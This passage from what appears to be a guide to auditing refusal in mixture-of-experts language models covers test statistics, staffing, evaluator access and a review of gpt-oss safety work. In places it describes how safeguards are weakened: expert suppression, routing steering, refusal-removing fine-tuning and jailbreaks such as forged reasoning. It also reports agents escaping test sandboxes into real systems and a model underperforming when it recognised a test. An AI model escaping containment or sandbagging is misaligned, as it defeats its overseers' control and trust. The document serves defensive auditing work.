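Testers need new prompts after ranking thousands of experts because some experts will appear to affect refusal by chance. If none of Qwen3's 6,144 experts had any effect, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would still pick out about 307 of them. The most extreme result would be the most misleading. If chance alone changes the number of refusals with a standard deviation of 2, the largest fall among 6,144 irrelevant experts would typically be 7 or 8 refusals, and it would vanish when testers tried that expert on new prompts.

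Testers also need new prompts after adjusting anything else, including the number of experts suppressed, because trying ten set sizes and reporting the best one is also a search.

When testers make several comparisons, they can tighten the standard for each. Holm's correction ranks the p-values, which measure how surprising each result would be if there were no effect. For nine tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/9, the next below 0.05/8, and so on until one fails. Marbut and colleagues made nine comparisons between experts that looked safety-related and random ones. Only the three for gpt-oss-20b had p-values below 0.05, and the researchers didn't mention a correction. Under Holm's correction, the p-value of 0.02 fails because it exceeds 0.05/7. The other two are reported only as "< 0.01", so we can't tell whether they pass.

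If the chosen experts were no better than random ones, they would still beat all ten random control sets 1 time in 11. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 19 random sets if testers compare only ranks. A very large gap can be convincing with fewer sets, but testers should report the range of the controls' scores as well as their average.

A control can also fail because it damages the model. When Zhang and colleagues retrained random experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, they got far fewer detailed harmful answers than when they retrained chosen ones. But random retraining also cut the model's MMLU score from 58.3% to 35.3%, while retraining the chosen experts left it at 50.1%. A badly damaged model will rarely write specific harmful answers, whichever experts matter for refusal. Scores for the random sets at the two looser levels would have helped to show whether the gap came from this damage or from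 the choice of experts.

### Utility and over-refusal

Checks on harmless requests guard against mistaking a broken model for an unsafe one, or a model that refuses everything for a safe one. These checks are rare in published work. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only 3 measured how useful the model remained.

A general-knowledge test can detect damage to a model even when its replies are still readable. On average, Zhang and colleagues' retraining lowered MMLU scores by 7.5 points and SteerMoE lowered them by 10.9, while the SAFEX method lowered them far more. Zhang and colleagues used 513 questions, so a single model's score has a margin of error of about 4 points, and a smaller drop in one model may be due to chance.

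A small set of easy harmless requests is a much weaker check. A model with a perfect score on 100 of them, as in Siddiky and colleagues' study, could still fail on 3% of such requests. They ran this check only for the gradient-ranked sets, so it can't show whether the other methods did more damage.

Testing for over-refusal requires a separate set of harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a computer process, because ordinary questions won't reveal it. The replies need the same three labels, since a garbled reply to a harmless question isn't a refusal but still fails the user. Both sets are most useful when run before and after a repair like Liang and colleagues', which made Qwen3 refuse more harmless requests.

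### Numbers that make two audits comparable

Here are invented results for an audit that suppressed 20 experts and compared them with 19 control sets from the same layers:

| Measure | Original model | Chosen experts suppressed | Range of controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, of 300 | 276 | 213 | 261–279 |
| Answered specifically | 12 | 51 | 9–18 |
| Answered vaguely | 9 | 21 | 6–15 |
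| Degraded replies | 3 | 15 | 0–9 |
| Alarming but harmless requests refused, of 200 | 14 | 9 | 10–16 |
| Degraded replies to those requests | 0 | 4 | 0–3 |
| General-knowledge score | 78% | 75% | 74–78% |

Readers also need a few numbers that don't fit in the table:

- **Attempts.** How many times the testers sent each request, and how many successes they required.
- **Changes in each direction.** Here, 68 refusals disappeared and 5 new ones appeared.
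- **Judge errors.** The false positives and false negatives on a hand-labelled sample from each column, with the judge's version, instructions and cutoff.
- **Size of the search.** How many experts, set sizes and settings the testers tried before choosing the one they reported.

Two audits that used different requests or different judges may disagree for reasons unrelated to the models. If both teams kept the models' replies, each can use its own judge to score the other's set. Any disagreement about the same replies then comes from the scoring.

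## Who should do the work and what access they need

A routing audit needs skills that one person rarely has. Someone good at finding jailbreaks may not know how to suppress one of the model's experts, and neither skill helps in judging whether a recipe for a toxin would work. Planners can choose the team by going through the tests and asking which result would be missing or wrong without each person.

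### The roles

Subject experts judge harm, because an answer about chemistry that an automated judge rates as specific and convincing may still be wrong. Without a chemist, the audit will count some harmless mistakes as dangerous and may miss a dangerous answer that looks dull. A prize-winner at a public red-teaming contest at the DEF CON hacking convention describes getting a model to summarise laws that did not exist. Writing for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the winner concludes that testing legal advice takes a panel of lawyers to design the tests and evaluate the answers.

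Prompt-based testers write adversarial requests and adapt them to the replies. Without these testers, the audit only runs benchmarks. The team needs to cover several languages, because prompts in other languages can raise expert coverage and somebody has to read the replies. The DEF CON organisers required English from the second day because their judges had trouble grading languages such as Japanese and Korean. An audit with the same restriction should list other languages as untested.

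An interpretability engineer, who studies the inner workings of models, calculates coverage from the routing logs and runs the suppression tests. Without one, a team might not be able to tell which experts its prompts reached, even with the full weights. The serving engineer reproduces the configuration that customers will use, so that the team doesn't, for example, test a model with 8 experts per token and then approve a service that runs 6.

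The statistician decides before testing how many requests and control sets the audit needs. Otherwise the luckiest of several thousand experts will look like a discovery. Weak design is common in neighbouring fields too. A July 2025 report by UK AISI criticised many tests of whether models secretly misbehave for lacking hypotheses and control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*

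These people also need to talk to each other. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a team from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The team first thought attackers couldn't exploit them, but then it combined conventional security work with methods specific to AI agents in an attack that succeeded about half the time. In a routing audit, a prompt tester might dismiss as noise a harmful answer that appears only at busy hours, whereas a serving engineer would suspect a capacity limit.

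The last role is containment, and events in 2026 showed why a named person should hold it. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found model activity extending beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests, some of which deliberately lower a model's safeguards. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that Claude models also got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into the systems of real organisations.

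A model that only writes text in a chat window poses little risk of this kind, but suppression and fine-tuning can leave a model with few refusals, and some tests let the model browse or run code. Before the first run, the containment lead should try to reach the internet from inside the test environment and confirm that the attempt fails. The lead also controls who can copy the altered weights, deletes them afterwards and can stop any test. The lead's own results shouldn't depend on finishing the run.

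### An illustrative staffing plan

The figures below are invented and show proportions only. The small audit is for the insurer in the scoping examples, and the large one is for the laboratory about to publish its model's weights. The laboratory's interpretability engineers also do the fine-tuning.

| | Insurer | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Subject experts | 4 person-days | 30 person-days |
| Prompt-based testers | 10 | 40 |
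| Interpretability engineers | 0 | 35 |
| Serving engineers | 1 | 20 |
| Statistician | 3 | 15 |
| Containment lead | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 20 | 160 |
| Replies generated | 10,000 | 80,500 |
| Computing | API charges for 5 million tokens of replies | 11 GPU-hours for replies, 300 for fine-tuning, scoring and reruns |

The insurer's testers send 500 requests ten times each on two different days. The laboratory's audit uses 80,500 replies, of which 50,500 come from suppressing experts. For these, the team runs 500 requests on the original model and then, at each of five set sizes, on versions with one chosen set of experts or one of 19 control sets suppressed, which makes 101 versions in total. The other 30,000 replies come from sending the same requests ten times under each of six serving configurations. At 500 tokens a reply and 1,000 tokens a second, one GPU would generate the laboratory's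 replies in about 11 hours.

Reading every reply, at two minutes each, would take one person 383 seven-hour working days. An automated judge therefore has to label all the replies while subject experts check a sample. Reading 2,500 replies each would take two experts 24 of their combined 30 days.

Larger models affect computing costs more than staffing, because the server has to store every expert. At 4 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters take up 800 GB, which would fill ten 80 GB GPUs and leave no room for anything else.

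Real engagements vary in size even more than these two, though the following examples are not routing audits. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, or about 30 person-days. Apollo Research, another evaluator, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, or roughly 500 person-days, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

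### Matching access to tests

| Access | Tests it allows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Refusal rates, jailbreaks, over-refusal, tests of the whole service | Which experts ran |
| Text and router scores | Expert coverage; routing in prompts and replies | Whether an expert affects refusal |
| Configurable serving | The same prompts under different precision, batching, capacity and experts per token; suppression, if the provider builds a switch for it | How the model behaves after retraining |
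| Full weights | Suppression, gradient ranking, fine-tuning, restoring old routes | How a particular host runs the model |

Auditors need records from the host even when they have the full weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats access to material such as documentation, logs, source code and training data as a separate category, called "outside-the-box" access. The host's record of its live serving configuration belongs in this category. The paper describes this access as highly limited at present and notes that outsiders often get only an API, at the developer's discretion.

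Whether text alone is enough depends on the question. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that testers cannot efficiently cover the range of possible inputs by sampling, so their results depend on how well they prompt. It also cites earlier work in which text-only methods were unreliable for finding jailbreaks and hidden triggers.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job. They varied how much of the audited model each probe could see, how many queries it had and how large it was.

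One task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. Seeing inside the classifier reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while adding queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probes were moderately large. An auditor can estimate this gap from the outputs alone because it depends only on their averages.

In another task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. A probe with access to only the final prediction did no better than guessing, regardless of the number of queries. Access to the raw score and the hidden layers raised the AUROC by about 0.19 on average.

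The last task was to detect lies told by four open language models. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden states, the average AUROC was 0.90. With the hidden states of a single layer, it was 0.92 for 100 transcripts and 0.98 for 3,000. Adding more layers helped little, except in one model. But even with full access, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 when the probes were tested on kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on. A detector trained on routing logs will probably have a similar problem.

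None of these jobs involved routing or refusal, and the first two used tiny classifiers, so their numbers don't apply here, but the reasoning probably does. A refusal rate is an average over outputs, like the gap between groups, so an auditor who wants a better estimate of it should ask for more queries before asking for router scores. Checking that a provider suppressed the experts it claims to have suppressed is more like the second job, and an auditor may never be able to do it from replies alone.

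### Deeper access without handing over the weights

A developer can let auditors run most of these tests while keeping the weights on its own machines. For suppression, it could build an interface that accepts a list of experts, disables them and returns the model's replies. The auditors should give each list a neutral code so that the developer's staff can't tell the chosen set from the controls. Submitting some lists twice under different codes would catch careless mistakes, but not someone determined to cheat.

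Trusted execution environments are protected areas of a processor that shield a model's weights while it runs and can supply cryptographic proof of which software is running. The European code of practice lists them among the ways to protect unreleased weights. The same kind of cryptographic proof could show auditors that a test ran on the agreed model with the agreed settings.

Trade secrets are a bigger obstacle for routing audits than for most others, because the number of experts and the way the router selects them are part of the architecture. When Anthropic gave METR access to its internal systems in October 2026, it put model architecture off limits, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes a narrower restriction, under which Anthropic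 may redact "certain model architecture details" from what METR publishes. METR might be unable to measure expert coverage at all under the restriction Reuters describes, while under CNA's version it could measure coverage but might have to leave some details out of what it publishes.

As a compromise, the developer could replace the real expert and layer numbers with random codes that stay the same throughout the audit. Auditors could still calculate coverage and build layer-matched controls. They would learn how many experts the model has, but not how its layers are arranged.

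### Kinds of tester

| | Skill | Independence | Coverage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Knows the architecture and serving software | Lowest | Can use every level of access, before release | Salaries, but little delay over access |
| Contracted experts | Deep in one field | Limited if the developer chooses and pays them | Narrow | High per day |
| Independent institute | Strong on test design; some can handle classified subjects | Higher, but dependent on the developer for access | Whatever the agreement allows | Staff time, plus long negotiations |
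| Public contest | Very uneven | High, within the organisers' rules | Many styles of attack, usually by text | Prizes and a large amount of judging |
| Automated agents | Tireless, with weaker judgement | Same as whoever runs them | Many variants of known attacks | Computing and human checking |

An internal team is well suited to running suppression and serving tests, which need constant access to the underlying systems, but poorly suited to deciding whether the results are good enough to release the model. Outside testers make different choices about what to look for. OpenAI says it asks independent laboratories to apply their own methods in open-ended tests. According to METR (2025), OpenAI adopted 9 of the 17 recommendations that outside reviewers made on its gpt-oss tests.

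Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, reports that few organisations can assess the most advanced models rigorously and securely. It considers outside assessors most useful for highly specialised or classified subjects, where a developer may lack data or expertise. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a balance of power that favours developers over assessors, potential conflicts of interest, and a lack of uniform rules.

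Even a fully independent institute can learn only what its terms of access allow. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The only outside investigation, according to Goyal and colleagues, consisted of three researchers working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public.

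Contests bring in people nobody would have thought to hire. The DEF CON winner's finding led to a change in the model card. But the organisers required 20 different prompts and hundreds of samples for the top prize tier, and the winner found the model slow to respond, so demonstrating even a good idea took a lot of work. Contestants also look for whatever wins prizes. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* (Weedon, 2025) points out that OpenAI's $500,000 contest for gpt-oss asked for new vulnerabilities. Contestants therefore had no prize incentive to show that 200 rarely used experts behave normally.

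Automated agents look well suited to that sort of dull, systematic work. They can also attack effectively, as the automated attacker in Liang and colleagues' tests did. They seem less suited to judging what the results mean. The Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They described the agents' judgement and reliability as "significantly worse" than human researchers', according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Analysing an incident differs from red teaming, but auditors need the same kind of judgement to decide whether an odd reply matters. It seems sensible to let agents generate and repeat attacks, and to have people confirm every finding that goes into the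 report.

For the insurer, contracted testers and one subject expert are probably enough. The laboratory would do better to run the expert-level tests internally and have an institute choose the control sets and recheck a sample. A contest could follow once the team has fixed the weaknesses it knows about.

### What the European code promises evaluators

The EU Code of Practice has the most detailed provisions of the documents discussed here. In the text published by the Future of Life Institute, signatories promise that evaluation teams will combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Suggested qualifications are a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used, or three years' work in the field. The list does not mention model-serving engineers or statisticians, although general technical experience could cover both.

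Teams also get adequate access, which can include internal activity, gradients, raw outputs and a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code's wording extends to "other technical details", so an evaluator could reasonably ask for router scores, although the code doesn't mention them. The code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and methods. Eight people working for 20 days would supply the 160 person-days in the plan above. Signatories also promise adequate computing, staffing and engineering support.

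Independent outsiders must also take part, with two exceptions. A signatory can do without them if its model is similar to, or safer than, one already assessed as safe. It can also do without them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Few qualified organisations exist, so the second exception may matter a good deal, especially for a subject as specialised as routing.

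Signatories also agree not to store or analyse the evaluators' prompts and replies without permission. This protects a routing audit because a developer that saw the test prompts could train the model to refuse those prompts and little else.

After releasing a model, signatories to the code give a number of outside evaluators free access to its most capable version and its least protected one. They can provide this access through an API, on their premises, on their own hardware or by publishing the weights. The code doesn't cover small open MoE models, so it doesn't require firms that host them to give testers this access.

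### What became of the embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. By late November, Anthropic had come close to doing this for one organisation, and OpenAI had not done so for any.

The first arguments were about what evaluators could publish. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over this, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

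Ten days later, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems much like that of its own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish.

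Anthropic's first named partner was Faculty, owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, and this arrangement clearly does not meet that standard.

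OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Depending on the task, they can receive saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring records, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Critics pointed out that none of the four firms has access to the company's internal chat, and that Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI approved in advance, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

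The disclosure terms are better than the critics' summary suggests. They bar OpenAI from asking Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and they let Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But the projects are short and on chosen subjects, and Mowshowitz observes that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

None of the announced projects is about routing either. Goodfire's is the closest, since its researchers will analyse model internals during training, but they will work mainly for OpenAI's staff. Source code and saved models would be enough for suppression tests if a later agreement covered them.

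### Harmful material and legal protection

In the laboratory's plan, two experts each spend about 12 days reading replies to harmful requests. That can be distressing, and the European code's list of resources for evaluators doesn't mention their welfare. The audit lead can limit the exposure by sending testers only the replies that need human judgement, spreading the reading over several weeks and letting them decline a subject without giving a reason. Counselling should be available during and after the work. Some material, most clearly sexual images of children, is illegal to create or possess for any purpose, so the team needs legal advice before it tests anything close to that.

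Outside researchers face legal risks because a successful jailbreak may violate the terms of service they accepted. Signatories of the European code promise not to retaliate legally or technically against independent evaluators for their tests or publications. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use findings as threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

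This protection binds only the companies that sign. Because it appears in a passage about evaluators to whom the company has given access, it may not cover a researcher who finds a weakness through an ordinary paid account. It also can't stop a lawsuit from a third party whose systems a test reaches. Outsiders should therefore get written permission that specifies the accounts, methods and dates, and who may publish what. They should read the confidentiality clause carefully, since Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

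Employees who help outsiders take risks too. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration, and he expects this to discourage others. The experts who led the drafting of the European code's safety chapter acknowledged that current legal protection for whistleblowers is limited. They recommended that the EU's AI Office open a dedicated channel for anonymous reports.

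## What published safety documents say about routing

The model card for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, describes their routing in detail but does not mention any test that recorded or deliberately changed which experts ran. The release is a useful example because OpenAI published the architecture and several groups then examined the models. OpenAI ran its own safety tests and simulated an attacker who retrains the model. Outside reviewers commented on that simulation, and a public contest paid people to find further weaknesses.

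### What the model card documents

OpenAI gives enough detail about its gpt-oss models for readers to calculate expert coverage. The gpt-oss-120b model has 4,608 experts, and gpt-oss-20b has 768, with 32 in each of its 24 layers. Both models select four experts per token in every layer.

The card also documents numerical precision. OpenAI did the later stages of training with the expert weights stored at 4.25 bits per parameter, which lets the larger model fit on a single 80 GB GPU. A host that runs the file as downloaded therefore uses the precision OpenAI trained the model for, but one that compresses it further has to test the result itself.

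Users can set gpt-oss to reason at a low, medium or high level before it answers, which changes how much of the model a test exercises. On problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, gpt-oss-20b uses over 20,000 tokens of reasoning on average, and so makes about 1.9 million expert selections per problem. OpenAI ran its general capability benchmarks at the high level, but the gpt-oss model card does not give the level for the tests of harmful requests. Nor does it mention the serving program, the batch size or any limit on expert capacity for those tests.

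Those details matter because many companies serve the model. Infosecurity Magazine (2025) listed 14 platforms and programs that offered gpt-oss at its release, including Azure, AWS, vLLM and Ollama. The survey cited by Verma found that jailbreak success can differ between serving programs running identical weights, so OpenAI's scores may not apply to the model as a particular host serves it.

### The default safety scores

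OpenAI used language models to judge whether replies broke its content policy, and compared gpt-oss with its closed model o4-mini. The table below converts some of the published scores into failure rates. A failure is an unsafe reply in the first three rows, and a user's text overriding the system prompt in the last.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit non-violent advice, older test set | 0% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
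| Illicit non-violent advice, newer test set | 30.8% | 34.4% | 34.2% |
| Non-violent crime, with a known jailbreak | 2.1% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| User's text overriding the system prompt | 22.0% | 36.1% | 8.3% |

The first two rows cover the same category of harm but give very different impressions. OpenAI built the newer set to be difficult, with long conversations that resemble real use. It planned to stop publishing the older set because recent models score almost perfectly on it. On the newer set, gpt-oss-120b did better than o4-mini in 9 of 11 categories.

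The last row shows a disadvantage of gpt-oss. OpenAI warns that developers may be less able to stop jailbreaks of gpt-oss with a system message than OpenAI is with o4-mini. A company that uses its system prompt as a safeguard should test that prompt on the version of gpt-oss it will serve. We can't tell whether expert routing contributes to the gap, because the card does not mention o4-mini's architecture.

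The card also leaves out how many harmful requests each test contained and how often OpenAI sent each one, so readers can't calculate a margin of error, even for the 0% in the table.

OpenAI documents the number of attempts much better for its cybersecurity tests. It ran each hacking challenge 16 times and reported the share of challenges that a model would solve at least once in 12 attempts. For simulated attacks on whole networks, it ran 30 trials.

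Anyone reusing the scoring rule in a suppression test would also need to change it. A reply passes if it isn't unsafe, so incoherent text would presumably pass.

In the card's safety chapters, "expert" always means a person, such as a biologist whose score serves as a baseline. The chapters do not mention routing logs, expert coverage, suppression or tests with fewer experts per token. The retraining described next may well have changed the routing as a side effect, since Kim and colleagues later saw routing drift during fine-tuning, but the card does not mention any measurement of such a change.

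### The worst-case fine-tuning study

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the paper behind that simulation, criticizes developers of earlier open models for reporting how often the released model refused, even though an attacker could retrain it before using it. The OpenAI researchers therefore tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make gpt-oss-120b.

OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They played this attacker themselves, using reinforcement learning to stop the model from refusing requests and training versions to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third area OpenAI tracks, because they considered the model far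 from dangerous in that area.

The change was larger in biology. On long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score didn't measure its knowledge. After retraining, it beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. The model stayed below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

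The researchers compared retrained gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3 because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" threshold. Retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of the internal biology tests and lower on the rest.

Cybersecurity training made little difference. The original model never refused the hacking challenges, so removing refusals did not help, and the small improvement on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. Retrying helped only slowly, and the researchers estimated that solving 75% of those challenges would take 367 attempts at each. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably expose someone attacking a live system.

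The two documents differ slightly on the simulated networks. The card reports that no model completed a scenario, even with hints, but the paper implies that hints led to some successes. The paper's results come from a near-final version of gpt-oss and the card's from the released one, which may explain the difference.

OpenAI also argued that the release would add little to the danger from existing open models. It compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, but did not retrain those models as it had retrained gpt-oss. Doing so would probably have raised their scores and narrowed gpt-oss's lead, which would strengthen OpenAI's conclusion. But gpt-oss would be just as capable in absolute terms, and the researchers warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level through small steps.

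Filtering the training data seems to have offered little protection. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology-related sources, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. The researchers say they may not have reached the model's full capability, because their training sets were small and their tools simple. They also did not restore the filtered documents.

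The paper's main text does not mention routing or the model's individual experts. This omission is minor for the worst-case question, because retraining had already brought refusal rates near 0% and suppressing experts could hardly have lowered them further. But the researchers weren't trying to determine whether the released model keeps refusing when a host changes its serving configuration, and their results don't show whether it does.

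### What the outside reviewers saw

OpenAI asked METR, the researcher Daniel Kang and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio to review its fine-tuning method. METR received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and transcripts from o4-mini, which OpenAI had already retrained in a similar way. The reviewers could also question the researchers in a one-hour meeting.

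The materials METR lists include no results from gpt-oss itself. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments after receiving the recommendations, so the reviewers could still influence the design but had to comment without seeing how the model behaved. METR later checked the published paper, but did not test the model or judge whether OpenAI should release it.

OpenAI also limited what the reviewers could recommend. Each suggestion had to concern catastrophic risk, improve the tests or the effort to draw out dangerous capabilities, and be feasible within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations and later counted how many OpenAI had carried out:

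| Kind of recommendation | Made | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out capabilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Mitigations | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

METR writes in its text that OpenAI reported adopting 9 recommendations, one more than this total. The extra one may be a request for clear criteria for the "High" threshold, which METR classed as only partly addressed. OpenAI reports acting on 11 of the three reviewers' 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they marked as urgent.

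Some of the changes affected the evidence itself. OpenAI reran a protocol test using a corrected version after an earlier one overestimated performance. It also separated failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of ability. Without that distinction, the zero on biological threats would be easy to misread.

OpenAI rejected other urgent suggestions. One was to give the model several attempts in every evaluation and keep the best, which OpenAI expected to add little. Another was to drop the protocol test from its risk thresholds, but OpenAI kept the test because it measured something the other tests did not.

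The most important disagreement was about the thresholds. OpenAI told METR it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them or explain how it chose them. Outsiders can compare the retrained model with o3 and with human experts, but they can't check whether it passed OpenAI's own criteria.

METR describes its six most urgent recommendations individually, and none concerns routing. The permitted scope might have allowed a recommendation on routing, because steering a model towards particular experts might draw out capabilities. The transcripts METR received came from a different model, so they would not have helped it judge this.

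METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR states that the approval process did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper.

SecureBio tested the retrained model with benchmarks, longer design tasks and manual red teaming. The card's summary rates the model below o3 in overall reliability and depth, while the paper describes it as similar to o3 on average. Both may be right, because the paper's average covers four automated benchmarks and the card's summary covers a wider range of work.

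### What the public contest rewarded

OpenAI opened its $500,000 contest on the day it released the models. Entrants tested gpt-oss-20b, which can run on a desktop with 16 GB of memory. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they had three weeks to submit up to five problems, each with a report that others could reproduce. Suggested topics included deception, hidden motives, sabotage, misuse of tools and cheating on a task's scoring. A panel that included OpenAI staff judged how severe, widespread, new and reproducible each problem was.

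*Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), a notice from the German research centre MCML, reports that the contest drew more than 600 teams and over 5,900 participants. It describes a team that finished in the top 20 and studied weaknesses in safeguards that depend on the model's reasoning.

Durner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* describes the closing workshop, where 15 teams presented. His favourite entry showed that gpt-oss could treat a user's text as its own reasoning about policy. The team's evidence came from inside the model, where a classifier labelled the text as the model's own reasoning.

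This is consistent with the card's weak scores for protecting the system prompt. The finding also applied to o4-mini, so it isn't unique to gpt-oss. Durner's own entry covered socially manipulative wording, leaks from documents supplied to the model, and deliberate underperformance when the model seemed to recognise a test.

Holistic AI, one of the ten winners, concluded that organisations should test the whole agent system built on a model as well as the model itself. The company sells a product for such testing, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but a red team would have good reason to agree.

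None of these accounts mentions a finding about routing. Entrants had the weights, so they could have logged or suppressed experts, and the forged-reasoning entry showed that judges would consider internal evidence. The scoring may have discouraged such work, because a weakness tied to a few experts in one model looks narrow compared with a jailbreak that works on several models. A routing finding would also have been hard to apply to gpt-oss-120b, which has different experts.

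### What later studies added

Researchers have since used gpt-oss for several of the expert-level studies described earlier. Most chose the 20b model, whereas OpenAI tested mainly the 120b model for dangerous capabilities.

*Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (2026) examined several models, including gpt-oss-120b. It proposes a way to steer MoE models by subject without training, and reports better results than several other methods, including supervised fine-tuning. If the gains extended to dangerous subjects, an attacker could strengthen a model in a way that OpenAI's worst-case study did not try. Whether they do would need a separate test, because success in ordinary subjects doesn't establish it.

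| Study | Model | What it adds to the card |
|---|---|---|
| Fayyaz and colleagues | 120b | Changing expert selection and using a jailbreak together removed all safe replies in a test of 50 requests |
| *SafeStart* | 20b | Using 3 experts per token instead of 4 did not significantly change the attack success rate |
| Marbut and colleagues | 20b | The output of a single expert could steer the model away from refusing |
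| Zhang and colleagues | 20b | A refusal and a compliant answer to the same request used almost the same leading experts |
| Kim and colleagues | 20b | Keeping routing close to the original reduced the damage from harmful fine-tuning |
| Nuriyev and Kulp | 20b | Expert selections alone revealed most of the text in short passages |
| *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* | 120b | Steering by subject may improve performance without training |

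These results don't overturn the card's main conclusions. The alarming result from Fayyaz and colleagues requires control over the router, and anyone with that access could retrain the model instead. For hosts, the *SafeStart* result is more useful and fairly reassuring, though it covers only one reduction in the smaller model. It can't replace a test of gpt-oss-120b, which also selects four experts per layer but from four times as many.

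Even if OpenAI had published a list of the experts to which harmful prompts were disproportionately routed, readers could not have assumed that those experts were responsible for refusal. Marbut and colleagues found that identifying such experts was not a reliable way to find effective targets for steering.

### Comparing the documents

The table applies the same questions to the card, the fine-tuning paper, METR's review and published accounts of the contest.

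| Question | Model card, August 2025 | Fine-tuning study, August 2025 | METR's review, 2025 | Contest, August–October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the architecture disclosed? | Yes, including experts per layer and per token | The main text does not mention it | The document does not mention it | Yes, through the card and the weights |
| Which configuration did testers use? | Released models; adversarial tests used retrained versions at high reasoning | Near-final 120b model, retrained, at high reasoning | None, because METR reviewed the method | 20b model; settings varied by entrant |
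| Did they record routing? | The document does not mention it | The main text does not mention it | The document does not mention it | The accounts do not mention it |
| Did they test individual experts? | The document does not mention it | The main text does not mention it | The document does not mention it | The accounts do not mention it |
| Who did the work? | OpenAI and SecureBio | OpenAI, with SecureBio on some biology tests | METR | Over 600 teams |
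| How many attempts? | 16 per hacking challenge; the document does not mention a number for harmful requests | Up to hundreds, by extrapolation, for hacking challenges | Not applicable | Up to five problems per entry |
| What falls outside the scope? | Extra safeguards that other companies add | Self-improvement; training a comparable model from scratch | The merits of releasing the weights | The 120b model |

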